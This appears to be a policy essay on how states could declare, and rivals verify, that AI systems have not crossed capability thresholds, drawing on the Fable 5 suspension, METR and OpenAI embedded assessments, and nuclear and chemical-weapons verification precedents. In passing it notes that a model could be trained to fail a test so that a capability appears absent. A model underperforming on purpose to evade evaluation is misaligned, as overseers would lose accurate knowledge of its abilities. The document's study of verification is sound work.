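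Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the government's concern about Fable 5, and the government hasn't published its side. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* records speculation that the government was singling the company out, since the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

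Even so, capability was probably part of the reason. If weaker models could do the same things and the government left them alone, something else about Fable 5 must have worried it. The most likely candidates are the model's underlying power and the government's quarrel with Anthropic. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) links the closer oversight of new models to fears of misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request, which suggests that the quarrel was not the whole explanation.

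The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick warnings about serious failures of its safeguards.

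The episode supports the claim that a weakness officials would overlook in an ordinary model can get a powerful one shut down. This is narrower than the claim that high capability brings punishment. The way the episode began may be the most damaging part for honest reporting. Researchers found a flaw and wrote it up, and within days Anthropic's customers around the world had lost access to both models. The next company to find such a flaw in its own model, or a partner's, may be more careful about whom it tells.

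### What carries over from companies to governments

The drift in the Opus 4.6 survey carries over almost entirely to a national declaration, because the declaration starts from company findings. Officials could then add a drift of their own. If the testers, the company's managers and the ministry each turned one in five doubtful cases into "not crossed", only about 51 per cent (0.8³) would reach State B as "cannot rule out", even if no single office did anything outrageous. Pressure to reword a definition would carry over too, particularly if the same ministry drafted the definition and signed the declaration.

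OpenAI's candour about Astra is a much poorer guide to how candid governments would be. OpenAI knew from its framework roughly what it would have to do if a model crossed the threshold, and it could still sell the model afterwards. A government can't know in advance how its rivals will react to a declaration, and their reaction could do far more harm than a delayed product. A company also has staff who may talk and customers who can try the model, and some companies are subject to laws like California's that punish them for breaking their published rules. A government can classify the evidence and prosecute people who leak it. Governments have made false declarations about weapons as a deliberate policy.

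As with the Microsoft contract, a threshold becomes harder to agree on when one side gains from a crossing and the other loses. But the contract is weak evidence of how a state would behave under a voluntary declaration, because no court would enforce the declaration and no money would change hands.

Governments are also less unified than companies. A defence ministry may want to impress a rival while the trade ministry wants to avoid export controls, and the declaration could depend on which of them drafts it that year. State B would then have to guess the direction of the bias as well as its size.

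A government's exaggerations may go undetected for longer than a company's. If OpenAI exaggerated what a new model could do, thousands of customers would find out within days, but a secret military system has no customers who could contradict State A's claims about it. State B might respond to those claims by rushing to build a system as powerful as the one State A falsely described.

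## How another state could check the declaration

State B can fairly easily test a claim that one of State A's systems has crossed the threshold. If State A says the system can break into well-protected software, State B's engineers can bring a program and watch the system attack it, and a successful attack would prove the claim. The engineers should write the program specifically for the test, since State A might have saved up flaws that human hackers found years ago in well-known products.

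No demonstration can prove "not crossed". State B would need to know that State A has listed every covered system, that the systems tested are the ones on the list, and that the tests would reveal the ability if the systems had it.

Iraq's experience shows how hard it is for a state to prove that it doesn't have a weapon. In December 2002 Iraq declared to the United Nations, in roughly 12,000 pages, that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections over the next few months and found no stockpiles, but they couldn't account for all the material Iraq had once possessed. The United States, which already doubted the declaration, invaded with its allies in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and that the declaration's main claim was true.

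### Testing each other's systems

Several countries have national institutes that test AI models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. If rival states tested models jointly, State B's testers could choose their own prompts and tools, so State B wouldn't have to trust that State A had tried hard enough to find what its models could do.

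State B would still have to trust that it was testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. If the model is public, State B can repeat some of the tests as an ordinary customer and see whether the results match, but it can't do that for a model that never leaves the company.

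State B doesn't need to test every system. Suppose State A lists 20 systems and lets State B pick five at random to test each year. If State A has lied about one of them, State B has a 25 per cent chance of picking it in any year, and about a 68 per cent chance of doing so at least once in four years (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>). That risk might deter a government that cares about its reputation, provided the tests would expose the lie. But if State A leaves the system off the list, State B can't pick it.

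### Assessors inside companies

An assessor who works inside a company has a better chance of hearing about an unlisted system. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

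METR had already been studying Anthropic's progress on automated research since August, and its findings show why a foreign government would want someone inside the company. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording is consistent with that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

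METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. State B would have concluded from the public report alone that the status was "not crossed", but the private evidence was closer to "cannot rule out".

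METR didn't establish that the models had crossed the threshold, either. Its main analysis of benchmark scores found that by October Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With a threshold of 2, more access to the same kind of evidence might not show whether the models had crossed it. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

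Readers outside the company have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it describes. A declaration valid for 90 days would have expired by then.

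OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes those of Apollo's four-month one. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.) Several of the terms would matter to a state that wanted to check a declaration:

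| Term | Effect on checking a declaration |
|---|---|
| Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | State B learns nothing about the systems it can't test as a customer |
| Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | A tip about an unlisted system might stay private |
| OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for | OpenAI could keep a system out of view |
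| OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | State B might see a conclusion without the evidence |

The assessors can at least reveal that something is missing. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to attest to a statement. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

These pilots would do little to show whether a system has crossed a threshold, because they focus on alignment and safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad the programme exists, because nobody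 was forcing OpenAI to run it.

Assessors can cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A similar assessment of whether models have crossed a capability threshold could support much of an American declaration, though not the part about government systems.

Beijing would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit that works under agreements with American companies. A team with members from both countries would be more convincing, though either government might refuse to allow it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so the two sides would have to write their own.

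### The information barrier

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They need to measure a sealed container's radiation to confirm that it holds a warhead, but the measurements would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector measures the container, and a computer in a closed box compares the readings with values both sides have agreed, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The box shows a green or a red light, and nobody sees the readings.

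The host worries that the box will leak data, and the inspectors worry that it will show green whatever is in the container. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one at random to use in the inspection and another to take apart. They can also test the box on a container with no plutonium, which should produce a red light. Britain and Norway built such a device together and used a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead.

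An AI version would replace the closed box with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It might work like this:

1. Both states approve the test program and the cut-off.
2. State A loads its model. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the model.
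3. The chip runs the test and compares the score with the cut-off.
4. The chip signs a statement with a secret key of its own. The statement gives the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the words "below the cut-off" or "above" it.
5. State B checks the signature. Later it can ask a chip in State A's data centre for the fingerprint of the model running there, and see whether the two match.

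If the hardware is sound, State B knows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, without seeing the model or the score. It doesn't know whether State A has another, stronger model. Routine updates also complicate verification, because even a trivial change gives the model a new fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another.

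The hardware isn't good enough yet. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart found that Nvidia's version of the technology worked only on single chips and wasn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. State A would have the chip in its own building and could spend months trying to extract the key. In August 2026, IFP still considered none of the main verification technologies mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. Without secure chips, the states could use a data centre they both trust or have inspectors watch the tests, but State A might fear that the inspectors would learn too much.

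A fixed test program also can't adapt when a model does something unexpected. IFP describes an AI inspector that examines secret material, gives the shortest useful answer and then has its memory wiped. It could try new prompts and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, as a good human tester would. But both states would need to trust the inspector, and checking that it is competent and honest is much the same problem as checking the AI systems covered by the declaration.

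State B should also get only a few answers. If it could choose a new cut-off each time, 20 yes-or-no answers would be enough to narrow a score to about a millionth of its possible range.

The nuclear device confirms that several kilograms of plutonium are present, which is hard to fake. State A wants to show that an ability is absent, which it could fake by supplying a weaker model or training the model to fail.

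### Whether it was the right test

Even perfect hardware would confirm only the test result. If a signed statement proved that Astra scored below a biology cut-off, the model might still be able to help design a pathogen.

Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as a set of fairly narrow technical problems, and effective testing as a long scientific project. They think it may be impossible to prove that testers have found everything a sufficiently advanced system can do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is especially immature. A declaration about breaking into forty named products would be easier to check,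 though the list would still have to contain the right products.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned underground nuclear tests above a threshold of 150 kilotons. Seismometers around the world recorded the Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. Both states could see these measurements, which nobody doubted, but they spent years arguing about how large the explosions must have been to shake the ground that much.

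Seismologists convert the magnitude of a tremor, *m*, into a yield in kilotons, *Y*, with a formula fitted to each test site. For the Nevada site, the seismologist John Murphy gives

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

and for the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992) give

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

For an explosion at Semipalatinsk that registers magnitude 6.0, the Soviet site's formula gives log *Y* = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons, which is well under the limit. The Nevada formula gives (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, or about 370 kilotons, more than twice the limit. The formulas differ because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the older, colder rock beneath Kazakhstan, so the same bomb registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan.

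American analysts knew this, and subtracted a correction from the Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. They disagreed about how large it should be:

| Correction to a magnitude of 6.0 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 370 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 209 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 119 kilotons |

Analysts who agreed that a correction was needed could therefore still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was cheating. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that some Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of calibration explosions, but only after ratification. The United States put off ratifying it, partly because of doubts about verification, so neither side got the data that might have reduced those doubts.

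In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while specialists from the other country measured it close up. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. The Americans now had a tremor from a Soviet test whose yield they had measured themselves, which supported the larger corrections and narrowed the dispute. The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, with much stronger verification provisions.

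Two states could calibrate their AI tests in a similar way. Each would lend the other an older model that it no longer considered sensitive and whose abilities were well known from years of public use. If State A's testers scored a model at 30 and State B's scored the same model at 55, both states would know that a later 30 from State A's testers didn't necessarily mean a model was weak. This would cost little and require no new hardware. The rock under the test site in Kazakhstan changes little, but testers keep finding better ways to use models, so the AI calibration would need repeating.

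IFP wants the US government to fund research on AI verification much as it once funded Project Vela, which developed ways of detecting Soviet nuclear tests. An AI system in a closed data centre doesn't send waves across the world as a large underground explosion does, so the researchers would first have to find another signal to detect.

### Looking for systems that State A didn't list

Computing use is probably the closest thing to a signal that another state could use to check the declaration. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which data centres record what their chips do, inspectors re-run a sample of the work to check the records, and both sides see how much capacity is unaccounted for.

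Even a small gap can be large enough to hide a training run. Suppose State A has 100,000 chips that together can perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a month, and inspectors account for 95 per cent of them. The remaining 5 per cent is 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a month. If a new system needs between 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to reach Level 3, State A could train one within the gap in between 12 days and six months. Some gaps are innocent. Developers sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run they report as 10<sup>25</sup> operations might have used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

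Inspectors could instead limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. State B could then infer that State A probably hadn't trained a large new model on those chips since the last round of tests. It still wouldn't know what the existing models could do with better tools.

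None of these methods works on a data centre that State B doesn't know about. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips through supply chains, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. These measures are very extensive for a voluntary declaration. Barnett points out that a state that kept inspectors out of its military sites couldn't prove that it had no secret programme there, even if it had none.

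Intelligence agencies can look where inspectors can't, and they can sometimes infer a secret programme from missing evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so Barnett thinks it could be hard for a government to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Scher and Thiergart add that powerful systems may be detectable through their effects on an economy or an army, but they expect two of the most worrying uses, AI research and cyber operations, to be harder to spot.

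Whistleblowers may know which system is missing from the list, but telling a rival government would probably count as espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's secret nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. States that wanted whistleblowers to come forward would have to name an international body to hear them and promise not to prosecute. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that such a body could interview people who work on AI projects, which would help those willing to answer questions but not to volunteer information.

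Informers can be wrong, too. The American case against Iraq relied partly on a source code-named Curveball, who had invented the mobile weapons laboratories he described. State B may also be unable to show its evidence without exposing a spy, and other governments would then have to decide whether to believe State B or State A.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for a status declaration. Within 30 days of joining, each state must declare whether it owns or possesses any chemical weapons. A state that does must also say what it has and where, then destroy it while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) observe.

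Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Inspectors reached 21 of the sites within weeks, despite the civil war. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. Inspectors could weigh these chemicals and observe their destruction, which was complete by January 2016.

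They couldn't establish that Syria had declared everything. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look into the gaps, and Syria later amended its declaration many times, adding facilities it had left out. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents in places where Syria had reported none. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The OPCW still couldn't confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete when the government fell in December 2024, eleven years after Syria submitted it.

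Syria's new authorities let the inspectors back in, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might be relevant. Libya's 2004 declaration was also incomplete. After Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown, the new government reported mustard-gas shells that his government had withheld. In both countries, a change of government revealed more than inspections had.

The convention also allows any member to demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory at short notice. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may have revealed errors in its own information to a rival.

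Inspectors of AI systems would have some of the same difficulties and fewer clues. Nerve agents can leave traces on a floor for years, but State A could move a model to another building on a portable drive and wipe the original machines.

### Whether an unverified declaration is worth having

For the next few years, State B would have to take most of a "not crossed" declaration on trust. How much it should believe the declaration depends on how willing State A is to lie. Suppose State B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that State A has crossed the threshold. Assume also that State A always declares "not crossed" when that is true, and that if it has crossed, it either lies, admits it or refuses to answer.

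| How often a state that had crossed would lie | Chance of a crossing after "not crossed" |
|---|---|
| Always | 30% |
| 80% of the time | 26% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| 20% of the time | 8% |

The declaration has some value unless State A would always lie. Many governments that are willing to keep a secret are more reluctant to make a false declaration, because someone may expose it. Once declarations are routine, a refusal to make one is also informative.

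An exposed lie can do serious harm to the state that told it. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister assured President Kennedy that Soviet military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. A week later, the American ambassador to the United Nations asked his Soviet counterpart, "yes or no", whether there were missiles on the island. When the Soviet ambassador wouldn't answer, the American showed photographs of the missile sites. The earlier denials made it much easier for the United States to win support from other governments. The Soviet Union would have had less to explain if it had never said anything about the weapons.

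Penalties don't always deter false declarations. The penalty for Syria's came slowly, and losing its voting rights was minor compared with the benefit its government saw in keeping a weapon it evidently still wanted to use.

An unverified declaration is also useful inside State A, because a minister who has to sign it has a strong reason to ask each developer for a written answer first. Without the declaration, quite possibly nobody in the government would have asked.

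The main danger is that State B believes a declaration of "not crossed" when a covered system has crossed the threshold. State B can avoid most of the harm by keeping its defences unchanged. If it does, an unverified declaration seems worth having, because it poses little risk and gives State B a definite claim to compare with whatever it learns later.

State A could also make the declaration easier to check in future. On the day it signs, it could seal its test records and publish their fingerprint, using the same kind of hash as in the chip scheme. The text might say:

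> The Minister for Technology signs this declaration after receiving written answers from every developer listed in Annex 2. The fingerprint of State A's test records appears below. If State B disputes this declaration within five years, State A will open the records to a panel that both states have chosen.

The fingerprints wouldn't prove that the records were honest or complete. But if State A altered the records after a dispute began, they would no longer match the fingerprints, and the panel would know.
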